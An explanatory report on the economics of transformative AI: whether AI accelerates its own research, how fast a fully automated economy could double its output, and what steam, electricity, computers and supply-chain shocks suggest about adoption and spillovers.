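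Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether AI is already speeding up its own progress. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. The best Claude model's score rose 16 points between February 2025 and the version they used for comparison. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. If people's work is only a third of research effort, a fourfold gain on that work raises research productivity by about 3 per cent a point.

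The latest of those 16 points seem to have been worth more than the earlier ones, a trend the average doesn't show. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold leaves out chips, which may be the more important omission. If AI did 26 per cent of software research across the industry, that would contribute 0.26 to the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition, and automating about 15 per cent of chip research would then be enough to meet it. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's 26 per cent figure measures work completed, not its share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues' next steps include a model that treats software and hardware research separately.

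## How fast an automated economy could build more of itself

The feedback loops in research depend on new ideas, but if robots and AI did all the work of production, the economy could grow quickly without new ideas, because its factories could make more factories and the robots to run them. Today, a country that doubled its factories would not have enough workers to staff the new ones. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not. In Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth, full automation of production with no AI in research brings the sum to exactly one, which means steady growth. The speed of that growth depends on how long the economy's equipment takes to produce a copy of itself, which economists can work out from input-output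 tables.

### One industry

Suppose an economy makes a single good, which serves as both material and machine. It owns 100 machines and makes 100 units a year. Production uses up 50 units as inputs, and another 6 replace machines that wear out. If nobody consumes anything, 44 units are left to add to the 100 machines, so the economy grows by 44 per cent a year. In general,

growth rate = (1 − inputs used per unit of output) / (capital per unit of yearly output) − depreciation rate

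which here is 0.5/1 − 0.06 = 0.44. New machines start producing at once, so growth compounds during the year and output doubles in about 19 months. The other growth rates in this section also compound continuously. The result is the economy's maximum growth rate, the fastest it can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it.

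The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours the machines run. If they ran twice as long each week and wore out no faster, the economy would need only half a machine per unit of output. It would grow by 94 per cent a year and double in about nine months.

### Many industries

With more than one industry, growth also depends on how an economy divides its machines among them. Suppose an economy has 100 machines that never wear out and can use them to make either more machines or materials. Making one machine a year takes one machine and 0.4 tonnes of materials, while making one tonne of materials a year takes two machines and 0.2 tonnes of materials.

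| Machines making machines | Machines making materials | Tonnes of materials | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

If 80 machines make materials, more than half of the materials go unused. If 80 make machines, the materials run out after 20 new machines. Only an even split uses all the machines and materials, and it lets both industries grow by 50 per cent a year.

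For hundreds of industries, the same balance is

output = A × output + D × output + g × B × output

A is the input matrix behind the Leontief inverse, D lists what each industry needs to replace worn-out equipment, B lists the equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. Consumption and foreign trade are set to zero. The solution is a mix of industries that produces exactly what it needs for every industry to grow at rate g. If every industry depends on all the others, directly or indirectly, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that there is exactly one such mix and that no other mix can sustain faster growth. Industries that supply nothing to the rest, such as hairdressing, drop out of the mix.

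If an economy starts with a different mix and the goal is to have, in the distant future, as much as possible of some product such as ships or shoes, it should first move close to the fastest-growing mix. It should switch to making that product only near the end.

### American industry without workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applied the method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Binder started with 398 industries from the 2017 input-output tables, along with their buildings and equipment, then added the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on, and two new industries that supply robots and computing. In the model, every industry keeps its 2017 production methods, except that machines replace its workers.

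In the main case, a robot body costs $30,000 and, working almost round the clock, replaces about four full-time workers. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where one server does the mental work of about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment. The figure of 130 workers depends on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, which plausibly ranges over four orders of magnitude.

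The table gives the time in which output would double, in months, as Binder adds each cost to the calculation.

| Costs included | Plants run as now | Plants run as in wartime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| + robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| + mining and fuel that need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| + time to build and install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| + some consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

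Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, with output doubling every 9 to 14 months if the economy reinvested everything and every 15 to 26 months if people consumed part of it. A later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) All of these growth rates are well above the threshold in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which defines an explosion as a tenfold rise in growth.

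Current economies grow much more slowly than an automated economy could, partly because they consume about four-fifths of what they make and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. More investment would do little to speed up growth while the number of workers stays the same.

The result is not specific to the United States. Using coarser data and assuming that labour is free, Binder finds doubling times of 1 to 1.8 years for 16 rich countries, after leaving out Britain and Ireland because of problems in their data.

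The cost of replacing workers matters more than Binder's article suggests. It calls the effect of a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips insignificant, but in the original calculation, with plants run as in wartime, that rise lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Doubling every 18 months is still extraordinarily fast, so the conclusion still holds.

### Machinery, metals, construction and energy

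The fastest-growing mix is very different from today's economy.

| Industry | Multiple of its present share | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 11 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4 | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 5.8 | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction | 4.1 | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 | 1.8% | 6.2% |
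| Robots | – | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | – | 0.5% |

Machinery, metals and construction make up about 7 per cent of output now and would make up half of it. The shares are calculated at today's prices, which would change a great deal, so the multiple by which each share changes is a better guide than the exact percentage. These results support the finding of Ho and colleagues that construction matters mainly through later investment. The industries that supply AI and robots would remain small, although everything else in the calculation depends on them.

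A later post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses an industry's payback time to measure how tightly it limits growth. The payback time is how long the industry's equipment takes to make enough of the industry's own product to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. The whole economy cannot grow faster than one divided by the payback time of any industry, whatever that industry's size. A payback time of half a year, for example, limits growth to 200 per cent a year.

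| Industry | Payback time now | Payback time if solar panels supply all energy |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With today's fuels, the economy could grow by at most 115 per cent a year in this version of the calculation, and that limit comes from all the industries together. Even oil and gas, which have the longest payback time, would alone allow growth of 900 per cent a year. If solar panels supply the energy, the economy's maximum falls to 48 per cent. Electric power is largely responsible for that limit, since it alone would hold growth to 64 per cent.

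Fossil fuels could support only the first few doublings. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, argues that growth can continue in the long run only with a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels. Either the panels must produce enough energy relative to the energy spent making them, or robots must build them, and those robots must be made with robots and energy. Lemoine adds that coal and oil may have been necessary steps towards such an economy.

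Even the solar figure may be too favourable. With four hours of battery storage added at expected 2030 prices, Binder's main model gives a doubling time of about 18 months. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed. Binder has also sketched a solar power system designed to last one year instead of 25, which could generate as much energy in about ten days as was used to make it. Physics allows this design, but an automated economy could not start with it because it relies on a type of layered solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale.

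### Starting from today's economy

Binder also modelled how the United States could move to the fastest-growing mix. This model has 71 sectors and keeps consumption at today's level. Each sector can expand only as fast as its existing capacity and suppliers allow.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy is the slowest essential industry to double, since it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. Its output cannot double in the first two years after full automation, even if the economy reinvests everything it doesn't need for current consumption. If plants run as they do in wartime and construction has no delays, doubling takes 2.4 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of GDP invested, it takes 4.3 years, and the next doubling takes 2.3. By then the economy is close to the mix of industries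 that grows fastest.

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the first years, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and building workers. Factories might even hire more people for a time. Demand from data centres has already raised memory prices in the same way, but this effect would extend across most of heavy industry.

Even a small yearly investment would eventually let automated industry match today's GDP. Suppose investors put a share s of GDP into fully automated industry each year, and the industry reinvests everything and grows at rate g. Its yearly output, net of inputs and wear, equals today's GDP after ln(1 + 1/s)/g years. If the industry doubles every 14 months, this takes less than four years with investment of 13 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on buildings and equipment, and less than twelve years with 0.1 per cent.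 This calculation ignores the early shortage of machine makers, so the actual times would be longer.

### Methods designed for machines

Binder's main calculation keeps the production methods of 2017, which are known to work but which firms chose when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. Other methods would suit an automated economy better. It could do without offices, car parks and payroll services, and run every plant more like the best ones. It could also use cheaper buildings and machines that wear out sooner, because an economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the total for most of its life.

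An automated economy could also return to older methods. American firms have spent decades replacing workers with equipment. This raises output per worker but often requires more capital for each unit of output. If labour is assumed to be free, the maximum growth rate calculated from American tables has more than halved since 1947. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery may be the better design.

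With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The first change is the most certain, and on its own it gives about nine and a half months if robots also build faster than people do. The gain from shorter-lived equipment is much less certain because it depends on how far each kind of building and machine could be cut down, which the AI model Claude estimated without measurements.

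### A faster start with human workers

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. Then robot factories replace the workers and copy themselves about once a year. Finally, very small machines build things at the limits of physics. The second stage agrees with Binder's result, but the two are not fully independent because Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

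The first stage makes Davidson and Hadshar's account much faster than Binder's, in which energy output takes about four years to double. They calculate that workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. These multiply to twelve, which they round to ten.

The threefold gain from better organisation is the hardest to accept. Among American factories in the same industry, those at the 90th percentile produce only about 50 per cent more than the average from the same inputs, and Binder attributes about a third of the spread between factories to differences that AI could remove. AI might run a factory better than any current manager, but no existing factory provides evidence for a gain of that kind. Tenfold output would also need far more steel, power and machinery than exist now, so even better-run workplaces would have to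 wait for those industries to expand.

Davidson and Hadshar note that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. They estimate that it could double in about a year with current physical technology and plentiful AI labour.

### Chips, minerals and building time

One reader who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the most advanced chips could become the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is very complex and new factories take years to build. Another suggested that firms might find it hard to make more of the lithography machines those chips require, but easy to make more of the simpler chips.

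djbinder, Binder's account on the forum, replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs and that firms could make up for long delays by building more factories at once. Binder also conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector and that the model had not yet examined this in detail. The concern is reasonable, because a sector average treats a new factory for simple chips and one for advanced chips as the same product. The tables also describe American factories, although many of the most advanced chips come from abroad. If AI needed a thousand times more computing than a human brain, Binder accepts that growth could slow sharply, but expects the cost to fall quickly.

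Minerals are a weaker objection. The average copper ore mined has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now, so miners must move more rock for each tonne of copper. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne if the economy doubled and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. But mining is a small part of output, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful. Together, poorer metal ores lower the maximum growth rate only from about 79 to 77 per cent a year.

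Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Building an economy five times the size of today's with current methods would take at least 2,500 billion. Coal and gas would last longer, and firms can turn both into oil, but burning so much of them would severely damage the climate. The solar calculation therefore matters more than the one for today's fuels.

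Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that resource shortages would stop growth, because people have always overcome them through substitution and better mining. A reader answered that most people in history lived close to the limit of what their land could produce. Both points are fair, but recent centuries are a better guide for metals, which people can recycle and replace, than for land.

Construction delays slow growth more than minerals do. A factory that takes two years to build ties up materials that could otherwise have helped the economy more than double. Binder counts only half the building time as delay, because builders install some materials near the end. If plants run as in wartime and the delay for equipment is about a month, the economy grows 66 per cent a year with a six-month delay for buildings, 59 per cent with a one-year delay and 48 per cent with a two-year delay. Most factories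 now take one to two years to build, which means a delay of six months to a year, so ordinary building times would not prevent rapid growth.

These figures leave out waiting lists. Buyers wait years for power transformers, for example, but the detailed version of the calculation counts only the three months or so it takes to make one. That makes sense once an economy has expanded its transformer factories, but it is too optimistic for the first few years, when power supply already limits the building of data centres.

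### Who would buy the output

Factories now make things because someone eventually wants them, and one reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Other readers replied that the customers could be the owners of other factories, and that an arms race or a grand project has no natural limit. Binder makes a similar argument about competition. If two equal countries can both grow by 80 per cent a year and one reinvests only half its output, the other will produce more than twice as much after two years.

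Ordinary demand would also last for some time. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At a doubling time of 14 months, an economy that had reached the fastest-growing mix would need about four years to grow tenfold. After that, growth would depend on new products, military competition or investment for its own sake, which can't be predicted from an input-output table. Ordinary demand would also require people to have enough income, and their wages might fall if robots did their work.

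### Work that robots cannot do

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder would probably agree in part, having written that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen.

Binder argues that if automation were partial and people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, the same ceiling that weak-link models give. Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then. But production could reach that ceiling only if the freed workers could move to the remaining task. If that task were wiring new factories and only a fifth of the workforce could learn it, production could grow only fourfold.

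Fewer tasks also matter here than in Jones and Tonetti, because an economy could build factories at full speed without automating kindergartens or dementia care. But construction would supply a fifth of output in the fastest-growing mix, and Jones and Tonetti's list of lasting human work also includes rewiring. Robots will probably be able to wire new factories before they can rewire old houses, because new factories are more uniform.

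## What steam, electricity and computers did

Binder's calculations assume that machines can already do all the work. Firms adopted steam engines, electric motors and computers one industry at a time, often over decades, and economic historians have measured how long adoption took and how much it added to growth.

Much of the research on steam, electricity and computers uses the idea of a general-purpose technology, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed in a 1995 paper. In their account, inventions by the technology's makers and by its users make each other more valuable. A better electric motor makes redesigning a factory more worthwhile, and each redesigned factory gives motor makers more reason to improve the motor.

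Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that the makers of a general-purpose technology and the industries that use it both invest too little. Suppose a company can develop a better motor for $12 million, and three industries can each redesign their factories to use it for $4 million. Each industry gains $10 million only if it has both the motor and the redesigned factory, and it pays half of that gain to the motor maker. If everyone invests, the motor maker earns a profit of $3 million and each industry $1 million. But if the motor maker expects only two industries to redesign their factories, it expects to lose $2 million, so it waits, and the industries don't redesign their factories because the motor may never be developed.

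Trust alone would not solve the problem. If the motor cost $16 million to develop, the project would still be worth $2 million to the four of them together, but the motor maker would collect only $15 million and would not start. A large and predictable buyer can get such a project started. The American armed forces and space programme did this for integrated circuits in the 1960s, when few other customers would buy them.

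In the model from *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, output grows slowly or even falls after a new technology arrives, while firms invest in the inputs they need to use it. Growth picks up only when enough of those inputs exist.

### Steam and the railways

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured how much steam then added to British growth. The contribution came partly from workers having more steam power to use and partly from that power getting cheaper. A horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4 in 1910, at 1900 prices. British industry had 9.66 million steam horsepower by about 1910, so the lower cost saved it about £38 million a year. That was 1.8 per cent of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the forty years.

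Steam spread slowly because water power was cheaper for most users. In 1830 steam engines supplied only as much power as water wheels and made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. The early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. For the same power, a Watt engine needed about 12.5 pounds of coal, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century 5 pounds, and a very high-pressure engine of the early twentieth century 2 pounds. High-pressure engines paid off in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

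Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any. Steam reached other industries mainly through the railways. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital equalled 30 per cent of GDP. Between 1850 and 1870, railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, and engines in mines and factories added 0.12. Steam's total contribution therefore peaked at 0.38 points a year, about 80 years after Watt's engine, and fell to 0.21 between 1870 and 1910.

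These figures leave out any rise in TFP among steam's users. Crafts thinks it was negligible before 1850, because inventors had first developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power and canals had already connected the industrial cities. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) sets an upper limit by crediting steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, which added only 0.22 points a year.

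American railways show how much such estimates depend on the method. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by water and wagon instead of by rail. He called the difference the "social saving". Tim Leunig, also an economic historian, describes this work as the pioneering use of the idea in the study of technological change. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* reports Fogel's answer as at most 5 per cent of gross product and calls the figure "decidedly underwhelming".

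Later researchers looked at the markets railways let people reach. Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and estimated that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 64 per cent. New canals could have made up only 13 per cent of that loss. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, puts the economy-wide productivity loss at 27 per cent of GDP, or 24 per cent if the country had built the canals then proposed.

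The gap between 5 and 27 per cent comes mostly from Fogel's assumption, shared with Hulten's theorem, that the rest of the economy is efficient, so cheaper freight is worth what it saves on freight. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg found that many factories were too small, because they could not get capital or because they charged well above their costs. If an extra dollar of labour and materials in such a factory yields $1.30 of goods, every extra million dollars spent on them produces a gain of $300,000 that Fogel's method leaves out. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarising an earlier version of their paper that put the loss at 25 per cent, reports that railways earned society 43 per cent a year on the capital invested in them. The railway companies received only 8 per cent of that return, and a gap of this kind makes a producing sector invest too little.

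The larger estimate depends on how far factories were from their efficient size, which is hard to establish from nineteenth-century records. But if it is even half right, Crafts's British figures may be too low, since they rest on the same assumption as Fogel's.

### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

Economists most often compare computers with electricity, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. As Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts, David pointed out in 1990 that two decades after the light bulb was invented, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines.

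*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed as they moved from steam to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was working, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. The first factories to use electricity replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, known as group drive. They could get rid of the shafts only with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor.

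Without shafts, factories no longer needed heavy walls or several floors. Managers could put machines in the order the work passed through them, and rebuild one department without stopping the others. Manufacturing output per unit of capital fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives several reasons for the delay. Old factories still worked, so tearing them down did not pay. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when utilities began to serve whole regions from large power stations. They could do this partly because they had escaped regulation by individual towns. Firms then built new plants during the investment boom of the 1920s. Real wages were also 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, after mass immigration from Europe had ended,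 and this gave employers a reason to use workers better. The new factories needed people who could learn one routine after another, and employers found them among the growing number of high-school graduates.

By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78 per cent of the power for factory machinery. Manufacturing TFP, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for three decades, grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 manufacturing industry groups. Over the decade, TFP rose 76 per cent in manufacturing and 41 per cent in mining, but only 14 per cent in farming.

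Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.98 points a year to American growth in the 1920s. About 0.7 of this came from extra TFP growth in the factories that used electric motors. That 0.7 rests on a comparison between industries by David and Wright, which implies that unit drive (giving each machine its own motor) raised manufacturing TFP growth by 2.4 points a year, and manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the economy. The makers of electrical equipment and the power companies added only about 0.05 points through their own TFP growth. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the motors from that of the new hiring practices and assembly lines that spread in the same years, and David and Wright attribute the surge in manufacturing TFP growth to all of these together.

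### Computers and Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The remark, quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*, became known as the Solow paradox. American output per hour grew 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, but 1.2 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

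Economists took about 13 years to agree that computers were contributing a great deal, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* by Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Firms were making and buying more computers by then, but the statistics had also changed. In 1996 the Bureau began using measures of output that track buyers' shift towards goods that are getting cheaper, and in 1999 it began counting software as investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made wider use of hedonic prices, which adjust for quality, so a computer twice as fast at the same price counts as cheaper.

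Measurement therefore explains some of the delay. However, Crafts estimates that hedonic prices raised computers' measured contribution by less than 0.2 points a year, so most of the delay would remain. The table compares Crafts's figures for steam and computers with those for electricity.

| Technology | Period | More equipment per worker | Suppliers' own TFP | Users' extra TFP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
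| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | 0.02 |
| | 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | – | 0.20 |
| | 1850–70 | 0.18 | 0.20 | – | 0.38 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–29 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | – | 0.68 |
| | 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | – | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | – | 1.79 |

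*Percentage points of growth a year. A dash means no estimate. The electricity figures refer to total output, which makes them a few hundredths of a point higher than they would be per worker.*

By this estimate, computers and communications equipment supplied half of the growth in American output per hour in the years that prompted Solow's remark. Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists had expected more. The sector that made the equipment accounted for only 1.4 per cent of output between 1974 and 1990, and a sector that small adds little to growth unless its productivity rises extremely fast.

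According to Highfill and Samuels, the consensus at first was that the production of information technology was the main source of TFP growth from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, with little sign of extra TFP among its users.

But output per hour did rise among businesses that used computers. In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute traced nearly all of the speed-up in productivity growth after 1995 to six sectors, including wholesale trade, retail, securities trading and the makers of computers and chips. It credited much of the retail gain to Walmart, whose large stores, central warehouses and computerised links with suppliers forced competitors to improve. Hotels and retail banks also spent heavily on computers but gained little. As with electric motors, the shops that gained had reorganised their work around the new equipment.

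One explanation for the missing TFP is that statisticians measure the output of services badly, and services accounted for much of the spending on computers. Another is that reorganisation yielded less than it had in factories. In 2001, Crafts suspected that some of the gains had gone unmeasured but thought computers had probably not yet matched what electricity did for factories in the 1920s.

### New industries or wide use

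If the makers of a technology gain first and its users later, a government could try to lead in making it or in using it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares the two strategies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In leading-sector theory, a country overtakes its rivals by dominating the fastest-growing new industry and earning monopoly profits there before others catch up. In Ding's own diffusion theory, a country overtakes them by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries. These gains take longer to arrive, and the country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

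Ding tests the theories on three periods. Britain's rise before 1840 is usually credited to cotton, but Ding attributes it to iron machinery, which a large supply of skilled mechanics adapted to many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated synthetic dyes, but the United States took the productivity lead as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread from one American industry to the next. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, though many Americans had expected it to. According to Ding, this was because American firms outside electronics adopted computers faster, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers.

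Growth accounting supports parts of both theories. Electricity fits the diffusion theory well, since its gains came late and in almost every branch of manufacturing. Steam's gains also came late, but they were concentrated in railways, mines and mills. Leading sectors mattered too. Cotton's sales were about 10 per cent of British GDP, and Crafts puts its TFP growth between 1830 and 1860 at around 2 per cent a year. By Hulten's formula, cotton therefore added 0.2 points a year to growth, as much as all uses of steam did between 1830 and 1850. In the 1990s, making computers also contributed more to measured TFP growth than using them did.

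Britain's experience with electric motors complicates the diffusion theory. Parliament set up a national electricity board in 1926, most of the grid was in place by 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. British manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, but this was still far below the American figure for the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of organising work around high wages and could hire from better schools, whereas Britain let its apprenticeships decline without replacing them. This agrees with Ding's emphasis on skills. Britain's experience also means that the number of firms that have a technology can be a poor guide to how much they gain from it.

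The weakest part of Ding's case is that he is free to choose which technology mattered in each period. He excludes steam and electricity because they spread too late to explain the changes in national rank. Crafts's dates support this for steam, but a different choice of technologies could favour the other theory. Japan's long slump after its property and share prices collapsed around 1990 also had causes that had little to do with computers.

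### What carries over to AI

Firms that add a chatbot to their existing procedures are doing roughly what the Taftville mill did when it attached a motor to the old shafts. If the comparison holds, the large gains will come when firms reorganize, and they will be greatest where AI can take over the main flow of work, as motors did in factories and computers did in warehouses. Other sectors may gain little from AI for a long time, as farming did from steam. Jones and Tonetti's accounting of automation since 1950 is consistent with this, since they attribute most of the growth to machines taking on new tasks.

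David and Wright also noted that because personal computers were designed to do almost anything, each firm had to work out how to fit them to particular jobs, and for years many did so poorly. Language models are even more general.

Prices are falling and firms are adopting the technology much faster this time. The yearly cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire mill fell by about 80 per cent between 1800 and 1910. If AI services keep getting cheaper by 30 per cent a year, the rate that Haskel's figure suggests, their price will fall that far in under five years. For office work at least, firms already own the computers and connections that AI needs, so they can start using it quickly. Robots are more like electric motors, because a firm may have to rebuild its premises to use them well.

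AI could also do some of the redesigning. Engineers and managers had to invent the single-storey factory, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records or propose a new layout for a warehouse. This might shorten the period in which makers and users of a technology wait for each other. It would do less to reduce the other causes of delay that David and Wright found, such as regulation, schooling and old plants that are still profitable.

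AI differs most from these earlier technologies in its use in research. Computers helped engineers design better computers, which steam engines could not do for steam engines. Physicists explained why high-pressure steam worked only after 1850, when engineers were already using it. According to Crafts's 2001 figures, TFP in semiconductors grew by about 31 per cent a year from 1974 to 1990 and 49 per cent a year in the late 1990s, but the industry was less than 1 per cent of the economy and most other sectors improved slowly. AI may take over much more of the work of research, in many more fields. The nearest precedent may be the change in methods of invention during Britain's industrial revolution, which raised growth only a little at first but a great deal over the following century.

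All of this evidence comes from three technologies, each measured mainly in the country that led its use. David and Wright note that other writers have proposed much longer lists, which include lasers and mass production, but doubt that there have been so many revolutions. Economists also tend to call a technology general-purpose after it has spread, so these three leave out technologies that disappointed, such as nuclear power, which many people in the 1950s expected to transform industry.

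The delays are just as uncertain. Crafts counts about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. Computers took about 25 years to produce large gains if they start with the first microprocessor in 1971, but about 45 if they start with the first commercial machines of 1951. The delays shorten steadily only with the 1971 date, and three numbers in random order would do that one time in six, so the pattern is weak evidence that AI will take only a decade or so. Solow's 13 years are not comparable, because they count how long economists took to agree on what had happened.

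At least one forecast based on the analogy has so far proved too optimistic. In the early 2000s, Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the eras of electricity and information technology, found them similar, and expected faster growth in the first half of this century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Robert Gordon argued that computers were less important than electricity. American productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, and Gordon has been closer to right so far. David and Wright had warned in 1999 that the history of electricity could justify patience with computers but did not guarantee a surge.

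## Chips and memory: evidence from supply shocks and shortages

A shortage can spread from one firm to others within a year, whereas steam, electricity and computers took decades to change the industries that used them. Economists can measure this spread after earthquakes and hurricanes, which damage some suppliers and spare others regardless of how well the firms were doing.

### How damage spreads between firms

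Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, followed American firms through 41 natural disasters between 1978 and 2013, each of which caused more than $1 billion of damage. They identified who supplied whom from company disclosures, since listed American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales. When a disaster struck the county where a supplier had its headquarters, the supplier's sales growth fell by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points for about three quarters. Its customers' sales growth over the following year fell by 2 to 3 points, from an average of 10 per cent. They left out customers based within 300 miles of the supplier, which the disaster might have hurt directly, and found no effect on firms that were not buying from the supplier at the time.

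These suppliers made up only about 2.5 per cent of their customers' costs. If cost shares determined the damage, a 5 per cent fall in a supplier's sales would have reduced its customer's sales by about 0.1 per cent. The actual loss was roughly 20 times as large. Customers lost a significant amount only when the supplier was hard to replace, which Barrot and Sauvagnat judged by whether it sold differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. The customers' other suppliers lost sales too, because a firm that can't get one part buys fewer of the rest. The customers' sales did not later rise above normal, so they seem to have lost the business for good.

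The damage from the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 was more concentrated. The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6 per cent of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points, which on its own would have taken 0.1 points off national growth. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records on about half of all Japanese firms to trace the damage through the supply chain, comparing firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the network of buyers and sellers.

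| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

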